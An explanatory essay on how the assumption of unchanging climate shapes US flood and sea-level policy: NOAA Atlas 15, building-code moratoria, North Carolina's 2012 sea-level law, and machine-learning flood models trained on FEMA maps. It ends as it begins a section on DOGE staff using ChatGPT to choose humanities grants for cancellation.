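Volume 1 describes the climate of 2023. For a culvert that must last until 2080, an engineer would turn to Volume 2, which multiplies each present-day estimate by an adjustment factor:

future depth = (1 + 0.01 × adjustment factor) × present depth.

With a factor of 15%, a 6-inch storm becomes a 6.9-inch storm.

For the pilot, the analysts used two statistical methods to add local detail to each of 16 global climate models, which gave 32 simulations of daily rainfall from 1950 to 2100. They fitted GEV distributions to each simulation and estimated the percentage change in its design storms between 2023 and the time when that model reached a given level of warming. They then smoothed the changes over a few hundred kilometres, averaged the 32 results, and took the uncertainty range from the spread among the simulations. Few simulations cover storms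 shorter than a day, so the analysts used seven regional simulations only to work out how the factors for short storms relate to those for daily rain.

Arranging the results by warming level separates uncertainty about when warming will arrive from uncertainty about how it will affect rainfall. In a very high emissions scenario, the 16 models reach 3°C at dates from 2040 to 2078, but an engineer can estimate how 3°C of warming would change a design storm without first deciding when it will arrive. This assumes that extreme rainfall at 3°C is the same whichever year the world gets there, which Perica and colleagues accepted because they had no evidence against it. The pilot also gave results by decade for an intermediate and a very high emissions scenario.

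The design engineer then gets a range of rainfall estimates instead of a single number. ASCE suggests choosing a middle emissions scenario or a warming target such as 3°C. How much of that range to build for is a policy choice that no national rule has settled so far.

### The dispute over stationarity

A 2014 paper by Alberto Montanari and Demetris Koutsoyiannis, subtitled *Stationarity is immortal!*, answered Milly and colleagues' 2008 case against stationarity. They argued that every prediction needs something that stays constant, since otherwise we could learn nothing about the future from past data. In Atlas 15, for example, the location and scale change with global temperature, but the coefficients that link them to temperature stay fixed. They also argued that adding a trend without good reason can make predictions worse.

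Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby argued the second point in *Stationarity is undead* (2015). They reworked three published flood estimates that included trends, for Little Sugar Creek in Charlotte, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey, and added confidence intervals. Choosing the form of the trend added uncertainty, and once they accounted for it, the more complex models offered no practical gain in credibility or accuracy. They were open to using trends, but only if analysts identified a well-defined physical mechanism instead of extrapolating a trend from one river's record.

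Extreme rainfall comes closer to meeting that condition than river floods do. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, which is a reason to expect heavier storms even without rain gauge records. River floods also depend on dams, snow and how wet the ground is, so a heavier storm does not always bring a proportionately larger flood. In 2024 a National Academies committee, which Perica and colleagues quote, concluded that several lines of evidence contradict the assumption that climate change does not affect extreme rainfall. The committee judged that ignoring climate change generally leads to underestimates of both present and future risk. It had most confidence in changes that appear in both observations and climate models and have a physical explanation.

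Later work supports the same conclusion, though its usefulness to engineers varies and none of it determines the right design storm for a particular town. First Street, a climate-risk company, found in 2023 that once-a-century rainfall had already become four times as likely across a fifth of the country. Climate Central's *Climate change likely making heavy precipitation events more intense* announced a study that reached a similar conclusion for the whole world. In August 2026, after severe storms and widespread flooding in the Midwest, *Midwest is overwhelmed by rainfall caused by rising temps* (Sommer, 2026) reported climate experts' view that extreme rainfall there had already worsened and would keep intensifying.

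The critics' warning still applies to the details. Montana's gauges supported the simpler model in places with little change, and the score that Perica and colleagues used measures fit to past storms, which does not guarantee a good forecast. Climate models also have errors. One of the two datasets behind the Montana adjustment factors had understated extreme rainfall by 5–10%, and USGS's *Revised CMIP6-LOCA2 (v20240915) precipitation extreme metrics* (2026) updates figures to reflect the correction. Because an adjustment factor is a ratio, such an error would cancel out only if it were the same percentage for present and future storms.

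Some engineers would rather add a general safety margin. One, commenting on the ASCE bulletin in September 2025, objected that heavier rainfall is a forecast and not a fact, and said that designers should build conservatively first and add more for climate change only if warranted and within budget. Walker in effect answers that a uniform margin costs too much in some places, where detailed projections may show little change or even a decrease. The same margin could be too small in the Midwest.

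### The pause of 2025

NOAA released both volumes of the Montana pilot on 26 September 2024. In spring 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review of Volume 2. Ed Clark, who directed NOAA's National Water Center until the end of April, told the *Post* that the research was almost complete by then and the remaining work would not cost much.

The change of plan was public before any newspaper reported it. On 13 June 2025, *NOAA Atlas 15 Overview* (Smith, 2025), a set of NOAA slides, noted that "at this time" the full release would contain one volume. That volume would give present-day estimates from historical data, using a nonstationary method. It would keep the trend up to the present but omit the projections.

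Work officially stopped on 10 July, six days after the Texas floods. Officials told Freedman, for the CNN report *Trump administration pauses research on flooding risk*, that Volume 1 was continuing. A National Weather Service spokeswoman told the *Post* that the review was meant to ensure that research money went to the best use. Walker gave Freedman a different explanation, calling Volume 1 "the heavy lift" and Volume 2 "more of an ideological lift". Walker is an outsider, but this opinion fits Clark's account of the costs, since a review meant mainly to save money could have saved more on Volume 1.

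About a week after the official halt, following reports by the *Post* and CNN, NOAA received permission to continue both parts through fiscal year 2026. *Trump admin to proceed with groundbreaking flash flood risk database* (Freedman) put the pause in the contracts at about a month. On 22 July a scientist on the project told WUSF (2025) that the Commerce Department had reportedly approved the money for Volume 2, but that the team was still waiting for official word. Walker thought it naive to suppose that the floods had played no part. The administration reversed little else of this kind. According to ENR's *Work to Resume on NOAA Flooding Database*, the federal site hosting the National Climate Assessments had gone offline the same month.

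Explaining the restart, NOAA spokesperson Kim Doster told CNN that Atlas 15 would provide estimates "based exclusively on historical precipitation gauge data observations", an approach that "removes speculation". But leaving out the projections would not remove the need for an assumption about the future. An engineer who has only Volume 1 and builds a culvert to last until 2080 is in effect assuming that extreme rainfall will not change. For most of the country, that is less plausible than a modest increase, and the published table would not identify it as an assumption.

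### Where Volume 2 stands

NOAA's statements since then conflict. *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* (2025), from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, reported that NOAA had confirmed both volumes, but later documents are less consistent.

| Date | Source | Position on Volume 2 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Smith | One volume, without projections |
| July 2025 | Doster, in Freedman | Both parts resume, but estimates will use gauge data only |
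| August 2025 | ASFPM | Both volumes going ahead |
| December 2025 | NOAA progress report | Team worked on both volumes from July to September |
| February 2026 | NOAA information page | Two volumes, with estimates to 2100 |
| May 2026 | NOAA progress report | No mention of separate volumes |
| Undated | NOAA review form | Asks reviewers about both volumes |

The best evidence that the restart happened is the December report, which describes a meeting on 11 September 2025 where the team presented its Volume 2 adjustment factors to experts from ten federal agencies. The review form shows that the plan remained tentative. On it, NOAA asks for suggestions on its "proposal to implement" Volume 2 and asks whether results by emissions scenario would be useful in addition to results by warming level. The pilot had both, so NOAA may be considering a narrower Volume 2.

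On this evidence, NOAA had neither cancelled nor published Volume 2 by May 2026, and it had not committed to a final form. Volume 1 was also delayed. In July 2025 officials expected to release preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states by the end of that year. NOAA reported in February 2026 that the team had finished them and expected to release them by the end of March. In its May report, NOAA moved the release to September without giving a reason. A public review of at least 60 days must follow before Atlas 15 can replace Atlas 14.

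### How building codes take in change

New rainfall estimates affect building design only when the codes change too. Most American codes rely on ASCE 7, a standard that sets the minimum loads from wind, snow, rain and flood that a structure must withstand. Its 2022 edition, ASCE 7-22, at first kept the 1%-annual-chance flood as the basis for design. In May 2023 ASCE issued a supplement that moved most of the buildings it covers to the 0.2% flood, and essential ones such as hospitals to the 0.1% flood.

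That part of the supplement is a policy choice about safety, and engineers can still calculate the rarer floods from stationary records. The supplement also dropped a factual assumption, that sea level stays constant. Designers of coastal projects must now allow for sea-level change over at least 50 years, at no less than the rate already recorded at the site, but they are not required to allow for the rise speeding up.

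ASCE cannot make law, and neither can the International Code Council, the private body that writes the model codes on which most states base their own. States and cities decide what to adopt, and many are an edition or more behind. Interest groups can also influence the model codes before any legislature sees them. In October 2019 Christopher Flavelle reported in the *New York Times* that a written agreement between the council and the National Association of Home Builders guaranteed the association four of the eleven voting seats on each of two committees that handle residential codes. Government officials cast the final votes, but a proposal that a committee has rejected needs a larger majority to pass. Builders have a legitimate interest, since they know what changes cost and buyers end up paying, but the public could not weigh that interest while the agreement was unpublished.

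North Carolina went further in August 2023, when its legislature overrode Governor Roy Cooper's veto of House Bill 488, which blocks most changes to the state's residential building code until 2031. Supporters argued that new requirements would make houses less affordable. Affordability is a fair reason to reject a particular requirement once its cost is known, but the moratorium rejects most new requirements in advance, including any based on future evidence. If ASCE revises its standards to use Atlas 15, the revision will generally not apply to new houses in the state before 2031.

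California adopted a similar freeze in June 2025, also citing housing costs. It bars most new residential standards until June 2031, with exceptions that include emergency measures to protect health and safety. Neither state's freeze covers the storm drains under public streets, which have separate rules.

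## North Carolina's 2012 sea-level law

North Carolina's building code freeze had a precedent in 2012, when the legislature barred the state's coastal agencies from setting an official rate of sea-level rise for almost four years. Many news outlets reported that the state had outlawed science. Most of that coverage, and television satirist Stephen Colbert's mockery, concerned an earlier version of the bill, which the state House rejected 114 to 0.

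### The 39-inch recommendation

The Coastal Resources Commission makes the rules for building along North Carolina's coast, including how far a house must stand from the beach. The Division of Coastal Management, a state office, enforces them. At the commission's request, its Science Panel, a group of volunteer scientists and engineers, reviewed research on sea level in the state and wrote the *North Carolina Sea-Level Rise Assessment Report* (2010).

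The panel started with the tide gauge at Duck, on the northern coast, where the sea had risen 4.27 mm a year relative to the land. At that pace it would rise 15 inches between 2010 and 2100, which the panel treated as the minimum. For the upper end it used Stefan Rahmstorf's finding that global sea level rises about 3.4 mm a year faster for each degree Celsius of warming. Combined with warming projections, this gave a rise of up to 55 inches. The panel advised the state to plan for 39 inches, or one metre.

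Both the 15 inches and the 39 inches extrapolate from the past. The lower figure assumes that the rate of rise stays constant, and the higher one assumes that the link between temperature and the rate stays constant, much as Atlas 15 does for rainfall. To draw a curve that reached 39 inches, the panel added a steady acceleration *a* to the Duck rate, so that the rise after *t* years, in millimetres, is

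4.27 × *t* + ½ × *a* × *t*².

For this to reach 1,000 mm in 90 years, *a* must be about 0.15 mm per year per year. The sea would then be rising about 18 mm a year by 2100, four times as fast as at the start. Most estimates of acceleration in the long global record were around 0.01 mm per year per year. The forecast therefore depended on warming and melting ice, and the gauges could not yet confirm it.

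Opposition came mainly from NC-20, a partnership of coastal businesses, local governments and residents. It argued that a 39-inch rise was more than five times the current rate for much of the coast, and that using that figure would turn dry land into "fake floodplains", make roads and buildings more expensive and drive investment away. The comparison is correct for Wilmington, in the south, but at Duck the ratio is about 2.6.

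Critics also asked why the panel had applied the gauge with the highest rate of sea-level rise and the shortest record to the whole coast. In its *Addendum to the North Carolina Sea-Level Rise Assessment Report of 2010* (2012), the panel replied that the Duck gauge was on the open ocean and the least disturbed by human activity, while deeper shipping channels had altered the tides at other gauges. It added that the starting rate did not affect the 39-inch figure, which came from projections of warming and ice loss. That answers the objection to the 39-inch figure but not to the 15-inch minimum, which was twice what the Wilmington gauge would have given.

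The commission's first draft policy asked planners to keep a one-metre rise in mind, but by mid-2012 the draft contained no forecast. Bob Emory, who then chaired the commission, told Coastal Review, a news service published by the North Carolina Coastal Federation, that the commission had never intended to adopt a regulatory rate. NC-20 saw the draft as a first step towards one, which was understandable because a planning figure is easy to copy into a rule later.

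### Two versions of House Bill 819

House Bill 819 began in 2011 as a measure about how far oceanfront houses must stand from the shore. In June 2012 a Senate committee added rules on sea level, and the Senate passed the bill by 35 votes to 12. After the House rejected the Senate's version, negotiators from the two chambers wrote a replacement, which the House passed by 68 to 43. Governor Beverly Perdue did not sign or veto it, and in August it became law as the North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Study and Modify Certain Coastal Management Policies* (2012), Session Law 2012-202.

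| Subject | Senate version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| How to set a rate | From historical data, with acceleration allowed only if "consistent with historic trends" | No method prescribed |
| When | No waiting period | Not before 1 July 2016 |
| Counties and towns | Could study sea level but not set their own rates | Free to set regulatory rates |
| Other state agencies | Had to use the commission's rates | Could not set regulatory rates |
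| Next science report | Not mentioned | Due by 31 March 2015 |

The Senate version required one method of determining rates of sea-level rise and forbade another. The enacted law replaced both provisions with a moratorium. The UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for H 819 (2011-2012)* (2012) confirms that the negotiators deleted the language on how to determine the rates.

Neither version outlawed climate projections. The Senate version expressly allowed universities and agencies to study sea level and publish their findings for non-regulatory purposes. The enacted law ordered the science panel to review research on acceleration, deceleration, falling seas and no change in sea level. Until July 2016, it prohibited the commission and the Division of Coastal Management from defining a rate for regulatory use. Coastal Review's *CRC limits sea level rise study to 30 years* (2014) reported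 that the law forbade state and local governments from using the 2010 forecast, but the text left local governments free to set any rate.

### What the Senate formula would have produced

The Senate version required separate rates for at least four stretches of ocean coast. Multiplying the gauge rates in the 2010 report by 90 years gives these rises by 2100:

| Gauge | Past rate (mm a year) | Rise by 2100 (inches) | Share of 39 inches |
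|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 4.27 | 15.1 | 39% |
| Beaufort | 3.20 | 11.3 | 29% |
| Wilmington | 2.12 | 7.5 | 19% |

The exception for acceleration would have changed little. The commission might have persuaded a court that the acceleration already visible in the global record was "consistent with historic trends", a phrase the bill did not define. But even at 0.013 mm per year per year, one of the higher estimates the panel cited in 2012, that acceleration would have added only two inches by 2100. An acceleration large enough to produce a 39-inch rise would have been inconsistent with the historic trend almost by definition.

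In one respect the moratorium was stricter than the formula it replaced. The Senate version would have let the commission require builders near Duck to allow for 15 inches of rise. The enacted law barred the commission from setting any figure until 2016, and a building rule with no rate of rise effectively assumes a rate of zero. The practical effect was probably small, if Emory was right that the commission had no plans for such a rule.

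### Clauses that favoured disclosure

Several parts of the enacted law made assumptions easier to see. The panel had to state the assumptions and limitations of any predictive model it used. The commission had to compare estimates based on historical calculations with model estimates, hold a public hearing, and study the costs and benefits of having and not having sea-level rules.

The duty to state assumptions applied only to predictive models, although extending a straight line through past data also involves assumptions. The comparison corrected this in practice by putting the two methods side by side. *Comments on 2015 Science Panel Update to 2010 Report and 2012 Addendum*, a peer review of the panel's next report, described both methods as good but noted that projecting from tide gauges "assumes the future reflects that past".

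### The supporters' case and the scientists' reply

Representative Pat McElraft, who brokered the compromise, argued in the House debate that the panel had relied on an extreme model and ignored historical data. McElraft wanted science that everyone could trust before the state made laws that affected property values. Frank Iler, another Republican representative, warned that people could lose hundreds of millions of dollars. McElraft cited a list, compiled by NC-20, of more than 30 scientists who rejected the panel's work, but Coastal Review found that few of them had published peer-reviewed research on sea level or global warming.

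The panel's own documents gave the supporters a better argument. In 2010 the panel advised basing immediate actions on historical records plus reasonable safety factors. In April 2012 it conceded that the data did not yet show whether the expected acceleration had begun, and noted that one newer dataset lowered a projection of about one metre by 30 cm. A legislator could reasonably have concluded that 39 inches was too uncertain to put into a building rule.

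The scientists replied that a lack of clear acceleration in past sea-level rise was weak evidence about a warmer future. In its addendum, the panel noted that land ice was already adding more water to the sea than before 1993, and that all records longer than 125 years showed some acceleration. Susan Lozier, an oceanographer at Duke University, told the Duke Chronicle (*NC House strikes down sea level bill*) that relying only on past data was like predicting a 30-year-old smoker's health from the first 30 years of life.

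Legislators could legitimately consider cost and decide that protecting against 39 inches was too expensive. They could have passed a law that told the commission to plan for 15 inches and gave cost as the reason. The Senate version would instead have made the lower number the state's official estimate, and a home buyer would have had no way of knowing that cost had influenced it.

### The 30-year horizon

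The panel's 2015 update covers only the years to 2045. The commission, rather than the law, set this limit in May 2014. It voted nine to one at the urging of its new chairman, Frank Gorham, a coastal property owner whom Governor Pat McCrory had appointed the year before. Insurance Journal's *North Carolina Wants Shorter Sea Level Forecast* (2014) quotes Gorham as saying, "Our job is to make policy." He argued that a shorter forecast would be more credible, and that 30 years matched both the length of a mortgage and the period the state used to calculate building setbacks.

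How far ahead to plan is a policy choice, but the oceans respond slowly to warming. Emory, who cast the only vote against, wanted the scientists to look a century ahead and the commission to base its rules on a shorter period. Pete Peterson, a marine scientist on the panel, said that over 30 years "all the forecasts are crunched together", so the panel would not have much to do.

The panel's *North Carolina Sea Level Rise Assessment Report* (2015) supports Peterson's account. For the straight-line estimate, the panel multiplied each gauge's rate by 30 years. For the alternative, it added the local sinking of the land to the global rise projected by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). At Duck, under low emissions, that meant 5.3 inches of global rise plus 1.8 inches of sinking.

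| Gauge | Straight line (inches by 2045) | IPCC, low emissions | IPCC, high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Beaufort | 3.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Wilmington | 2.4 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

In the 2010 report, the straight-line projection for Duck and the recommended planning figure differed by 24 inches by 2100. In the 2015 report, the methods differ at Duck by less than three inches. The panel acknowledged that the emissions scenarios diverge after about 2045 and referred anyone planning further ahead to the IPCC and the US Army Corps of Engineers. It also examined whether the rise might slow down, as the law required, and found no justification for assuming it would.

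NC-20's Dave Burton still objected. Burton (2015), in *Comments to the CRC*, called the new draft much better than the 2010 report but dismissed the IPCC projections as not credible. In the same comments, the retired engineer James Early and two co-signers made a more precise criticism. They showed that the IPCC table implied a current global rise of 4.0 mm a year, although a source the IPCC cited put it at 2.8 to 3.2, and that the panel had never discussed the discrepancy. Their request to disclose an assumption was fair, but they proposed using the straight-line projection as the low estimate, which would have brought back the assumption that sea-level rise would not speed up.

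### Later evidence

Stan Riggs, a founding member of the panel, resigned in July 2016, partly out of frustration with the legislature's response to the 2010 report. He later told Coastal Review that the commission had also dictated what the panel could do for the 2015 report and whom it could talk to. In 2019 a commission with new members asked for a forecast of at least 30 years, and the panel decided to look to 2100. Gorham had offered updates every five years as the safeguard for a short horizon, but the pandemic delayed the panel's work, and the next report came nine years after the 2015 one.

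The *North Carolina 2024 Sea Level Rise Science Update* reports that tide gauges now show the acceleration the panel had expected. Gauge data and models both give a rise of 1 to 1.4 feet along the southeastern coast between 2000 and 2050, regardless of emissions. At the gauge rates in the 2010 report, the sea would have risen about 8 inches at Duck and 4 inches at Wilmington over the same 50 years. The Senate formula's projections would therefore have been far too low within a few decades.

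The 39 inches now looks high as a central estimate. The panel describes scenarios of more than three feet by 2100 as unlikely, though it cannot rule them out because nobody knows how fast the ice sheets will break up. The lowest national scenario it quotes is a rise of about two feet between 2000 and 2100. At the old gauge rates, the sea would rise 17 inches at Duck and 8 inches at Wilmington over that century.

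### After the moratorium

In February 2016, five months before the moratorium ended, state officials told the legislature that the commission was not considering any sea-level policy. By 2020 it still had not considered one, according to the Division of Coastal Management. No other state agency can define a regulatory rate, because the clause reserving that power to the commission has no end date. Spencer Rogers, a member of the panel, thought the 2012 restriction had made little difference, because the 2010 report was meant for planning and coastal towns were already adapting in response to storms and erosion.

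The state still calculates setbacks from long-term erosion data, as it has since 1979, according to Richardson's (2025) staff memo to the commission, *Ocean Erodible and Inlet Hazard Areas of Environmental Concern*. The usual setback is 30 times the yearly erosion rate, so a house on a beach that loses three feet a year must stand 90 feet back. If a faster-rising sea increases the loss to four feet a year, the 90 feet will last less than 23 years. The rule changes that the commission published for comment in October 2026 deal with ditches, sandbags and temporary structures for collecting storm data.

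## Machine-learning flood models trained on official maps

The regulation that keeps future conditions out of US flood maps binds only FEMA, so other researchers can map flood risk using any assumptions they think sound. Some of their maps still rest on FEMA's assumption of stationarity, that flood risk does not change over time, because the researchers trained machine-learning models on FEMA's maps. The models learn this assumption from the training data, so reading their code will not reveal it.

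### Learning from labels

Developers usually train such models by supervised learning, adjusting the model until its outputs match known answers, called labels, as closely as possible. They then test it on labelled examples held back from training. For a flood map, each example is a small square of land, described by facts such as its height above the nearest stream, and the label records whether the square is in the floodplain. If the labels come from the official map, the model learns where official mapmakers tend to draw the boundary, and a high test score means only that it predicts the official boundary well.

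In a hypothetical town of 1,000 parcels, the official map puts 100 in the 1% zone. The true 1% zone holds 160, including those 100, because storms have become heavier since the period the mapmakers' records cover. Model A copies the map exactly, and Model B marks the true zone exactly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels marked | 100 | 160 |
| Share of official parcels found | 100% | 100% |
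| Share of marked parcels that the official map confirms | 100% | 62.5% |
| F1 score against the official map | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Share of parcels truly at risk found | 62.5% | 100% |

The F1 score combines the two shares above it into one number, which is 1 for perfect agreement. A developer who can test only against the official map will choose Model A and report a perfect score, although the model misses 60 of the 160 parcels at risk.

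### The EPA's national floodplain map

In *Development of a spatially complete floodplain map of the conterminous United States* (2019), Woznicki, Baynes and colleagues set out to fill the gaps in FEMA's maps, which covered only 60% of the area. They divided the country into squares 30 metres across and used a random forest to classify each as floodplain or not. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which classifies a square through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it lies less than three metres above the nearest stream. The square then receives the classification that most of the trees gave it.

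Woznicki and colleagues built separate models for each large watershed. The inputs were terrain measures from elevation data, soil characteristics related to flooding, and land cover. FEMA's 100-year floodplains were the labels for both training and testing. Terrain and soil mattered most to the results.

The models captured 79% of FEMA's zone, and their F1 score was 0.78. If both figures describe the same squares, about 77% of the land the models marked was also in FEMA's zone. The models did better in temperate and coastal watersheds and worse in the arid Southwest. All of these figures measure agreement with FEMA, so a square that has flooded three times in ten years counts as a mistake if the models marked it and FEMA did not.

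Something similar may have happened along small headwater streams, where the models consistently found floodplains that FEMA's zone leaves out. This lowered their scores, as it did for Model B. Woznicki and colleagues regarded the extra floodplains as valuable information. They are probably right about many of them, but a score against FEMA's maps cannot show how many.

The headwater result also shows that a model does not inherit every fault in its labels. FEMA studied some streams and skipped others, so the forest could learn what a floodplain looks like from the first group and recognise it in the second. The stationarity assumption, however, affects all the labels. If it has put the boundary a foot too low on every river in a region, no label there shows the higher line, and the forest cannot learn it from any number of labels from the same maps. The model also cannot be used to map floodplains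 under a wetter climate, because rainfall is not among the inputs that Woznicki and colleagues list.

No law required Woznicki and colleagues to use FEMA's zones. The assumption is imposed on FEMA and carries over to models trained on its maps. They disclosed the source of their labels, as did the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which published the data for its online atlas of the benefits people get from nature. EPA's *Estimated floodplain map for the conterminous United States* gives the 79% as a comparison with FEMA's maps and warns that the data are "not meant to replace or supplement" them. It also says the data are meant to fill gaps in those maps. A planner in a county that FEMA never mapped could easily use the data for that purpose and overlook the warning.

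*Floodplain Mapping for the Continental United States Using Machine Learning Techniques*, a 2017 conference abstract, proposed using FEMA's maps to generate 100-year floodplains for any American watershed. *ZeroFlood* (2025) trains a large model of satellite data to reproduce simulated flood hazard maps from regions with good data, then applies it to regions with little, using a single type of satellite observation. This can carry the simulations' assumptions about storms to places whose officials had no say in them.

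### Labels from rivers and damage reports

Other developers take their labels from records of past floods. *Predicting flood damage probability across the conterminous United States* (2022) also used random forests, but trained them on the locations of reported flood damage. Such a model can contradict FEMA's boundary because its labels don't depend on that boundary. However, nobody reports damage in an empty field, so the model will tend to underestimate the flood risk of land that has not been built on yet, which is the land a planner most needs to know about.

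*Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing* (2026) uses high-water marks, the traces a flood leaves behind, as labels for predicting peak flood depth. Satellite images can also supply labels, but marking them by hand is laborious. *High-Resolution Flood Extent Detection Using Deep Learning with Random Forest–Derived Training Labels* (2026) started with images in which experts had outlined the flooded land, used a random forest to produce more labels, and trained a neural network on those. The network may therefore repeat the random forest's mistakes as well as the experts'.

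The largest body of independent labels comes from river gauges. Most models trained on them are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), neural networks that process a sequence of data while retaining information from earlier in it. They usually take a year of daily weather as input and learn to reproduce the measured river flow. Unlike a model that sees only terrain, which learns where floods used to happen, an LSTM learns how rain turns into river flow, and that relationship may still hold when the rain changes. Since weather is an input, a user can also enter a storm heavier than any on record, and researchers have repeatedly tested whether LSTMs give sensible answers for such storms.

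### Floods larger than any in the training data

Early results were encouraging. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reported that an LSTM trained on ten years of records, with suitable settings and rain gauges, extrapolated well to Hurricane Harvey. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022), Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested the common worry that such networks fail on extreme events and found theirs stayed relatively accurate.

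Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, ran a similar test on 531 American river basins. They trained their models only on years without a flood above the 5-year level and tested them on the years with larger floods. They calculated that level by closely following Bulletin 17C, the federal guideline behind FEMA's river maps. They compared a traditional model that treats the land as a set of buckets filling and draining, an LSTM, and a hybrid in which an LSTM sets the properties of the buckets. The LSTM had slightly smaller errors than the other two for floods up to the 25-year level. Beyond that, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equal. For the rarest floods, every model's error in the peak was about 60%.

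Guan, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Observed Extremes*, found much the same in 416 Central European catchments, where they withheld the years with floods above the 10-year level. The LSTM predicted river flow in general better than three traditional models, and hybrids did better still, but all the models underestimated the unprecedented peaks by more than 50%. Both studies show that older models also predict large floods poorly, and neither supports the claim that neural networks are worse at it.

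The two kinds of model fail for different reasons, and the LSTM's failure matters more for climate change. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments and then replaced real rainstorms with larger design storms. The networks had 64 memory units, each producing a signal limited to between −1 and 1. The last step adds these signals together using weights that are fixed once training ends, so there is a largest flow that the network can ever predict.

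The highest flow these networks could in theory predict averaged 73 mm a day, measured as a depth of water spread over the whole catchment, although the training data included a flood of 183 mm a day. In practice their predictions never exceeded 60 mm a day, even when Baste and colleagues entered 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, because the parts of the network that control what enters its memory blocked most of the extra rain. Larger networks and more data raised the limit but did not remove it.

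| Memory units | Training data | Theoretical ceiling (mm a day) | Highest flow predicted | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland and US | 194 | 110 | 299 |

In the three catchments with the strongest response, rainfall was 39% higher in the 300-year storm than in the 50-year storm. The LSTM's predicted peak flow was 6% higher, and a hybrid model's was 51% higher. An agency that used this LSTM to test heavier storms would see almost no effect and might conclude that the river was safe. For the worst storms, the result would be close to that of assuming a stationary climate, though the designers had not assumed one.

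Recent tests had similar results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, checked 32 hydrological models against physical laws, including the public version of an LSTM behind a global flood-forecasting system. When they added 526 mm of rain to a simulated catchment whose soil could hold at most 320 mm, the LSTM predicted that only 35 mm (7%) would run off. They had to supply some inputs artificially, so the operational system may do better. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) used five large language models to forecast floods from a library of past cases. All five underestimated the largest flood on record.

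Forecasters often train the same network several times from different random starting points and treat the disagreement among the copies as a measure of uncertainty. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (Gallant and Wilson, 2026) tested this method with ten LSTMs for 269 catchments in western Canada. Over most of the range of flows, the errors were about twice as large as the disagreement suggested. For flows above anything in the 1980–2005 training record, they were about 18 times as large, though some of that gap comes from the gauges, which are less reliable in extreme floods. The copies still disagreed more where the errors were larger, so the method can pass a standard check while greatly understating the size of the errors. Flows high enough to occur on only one day in a thousand during the training years were 2.3 times as common between 2013 and 2022.

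### What breaks the inheritance, and what it costs

A model trained on labels independent of FEMA's maps, such as gauge data and damage reports, does not learn FEMA's boundary. These data cost little to reuse, but their main drawback is coverage, since many streams have no gauge. They also come from the past, so a model can describe a different climate only if its inputs include weather or something else that can change.

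Physical models calculate where water goes instead of copying a map, but they are expensive. Woznicki and colleagues blame the price of flood modelling for the lack of maps in many American communities, particularly rural ones. Their method needed only public data and free software. Physical models can also be wrong. In tests by Li and colleagues, traditional models passed 76% of the checks that applied to them, and AI models passed 74%. Someone must also choose the storm for a physical model, and a modeller who takes it from stationary rainfall estimates reintroduces the old assumption.

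Hybrid models may be the best option at present. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) presents one that covers more than 800,000 stretches of American river. On a standard set of basins, an established LSTM typically misjudged the peaks of floods above the 100-year level by 59%, and the hybrid cut that error by about a third. The hybrid does not yet represent reservoirs, and it remains weakest in dry and snowy regions.

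Projected climate is the only one of the three remedies that deals with stationarity directly. An analyst could take a model with rainfall among its inputs and enter the heavier storms that climate models project for 2060. Even a model trained on FEMA's maps might give a useful answer if it had learned how the zones differ between dry and wet places, because it would then draw roughly the zone that FEMA would draw today for a town with that much rain. Because projections differ, the method gives a range of answers instead of one line, and it fails if the model's predicted flooding stops increasing at large storms. FEMA could not put the result on its official maps, because its own rule bars revisions for future conditions.

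### Use by public agencies

Public agencies now use machine learning more for forecasting rivers than for drawing legal flood zones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, has built a global river-flow model and adjusted it to account for errors in its own weather forecasts. Its paper *AIFL* reports a test on 2,000 river basins from 2021 to 2024, in which the model showed no overall tendency to predict too much or too little water in the typical basin. That is a good result for ordinary flows, but a model can predict the right total over four years and still miss a large flood.

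In the United States, Yang and colleagues compared their hybrid with two systems that they describe as operational: the physics-based National Water Model and an LSTM joined to a model of the river network. They counted a flood above the 50-year level as captured if a model predicted its peak to within 20% and its timing to within three hours. The hybrid captured 33% more of these floods than the National Water Model and 159% more than the LSTM, so the National Water Model captured almost twice as many as the LSTM. An error in a flood zone may go unnoticed for decades until a flood comes, whereas forecasters can check a prediction against the river within days.

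## ChatGPT and the cancelled US humanities grants

Machine-learning flood models take in FEMA's assumptions through their training data. Officials can also type an assumption into a prompt, the written instruction a user gives a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT. In spring 2025, two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body President Trump had created to cut spending, did this when choosing which grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). NEH is the federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museums. Within 22 days of first meeting NEH's leaders, the two staff members had cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

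Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony that scholarly associations and writers obtained by suing.

### From the executive orders to the prompt

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14151, which required agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. A second order that day cut off money for "gender ideology" and defined the term, but the first order did not define DEI. On 26 February another order required agency heads to review all their grants with DOGE within 30 days.

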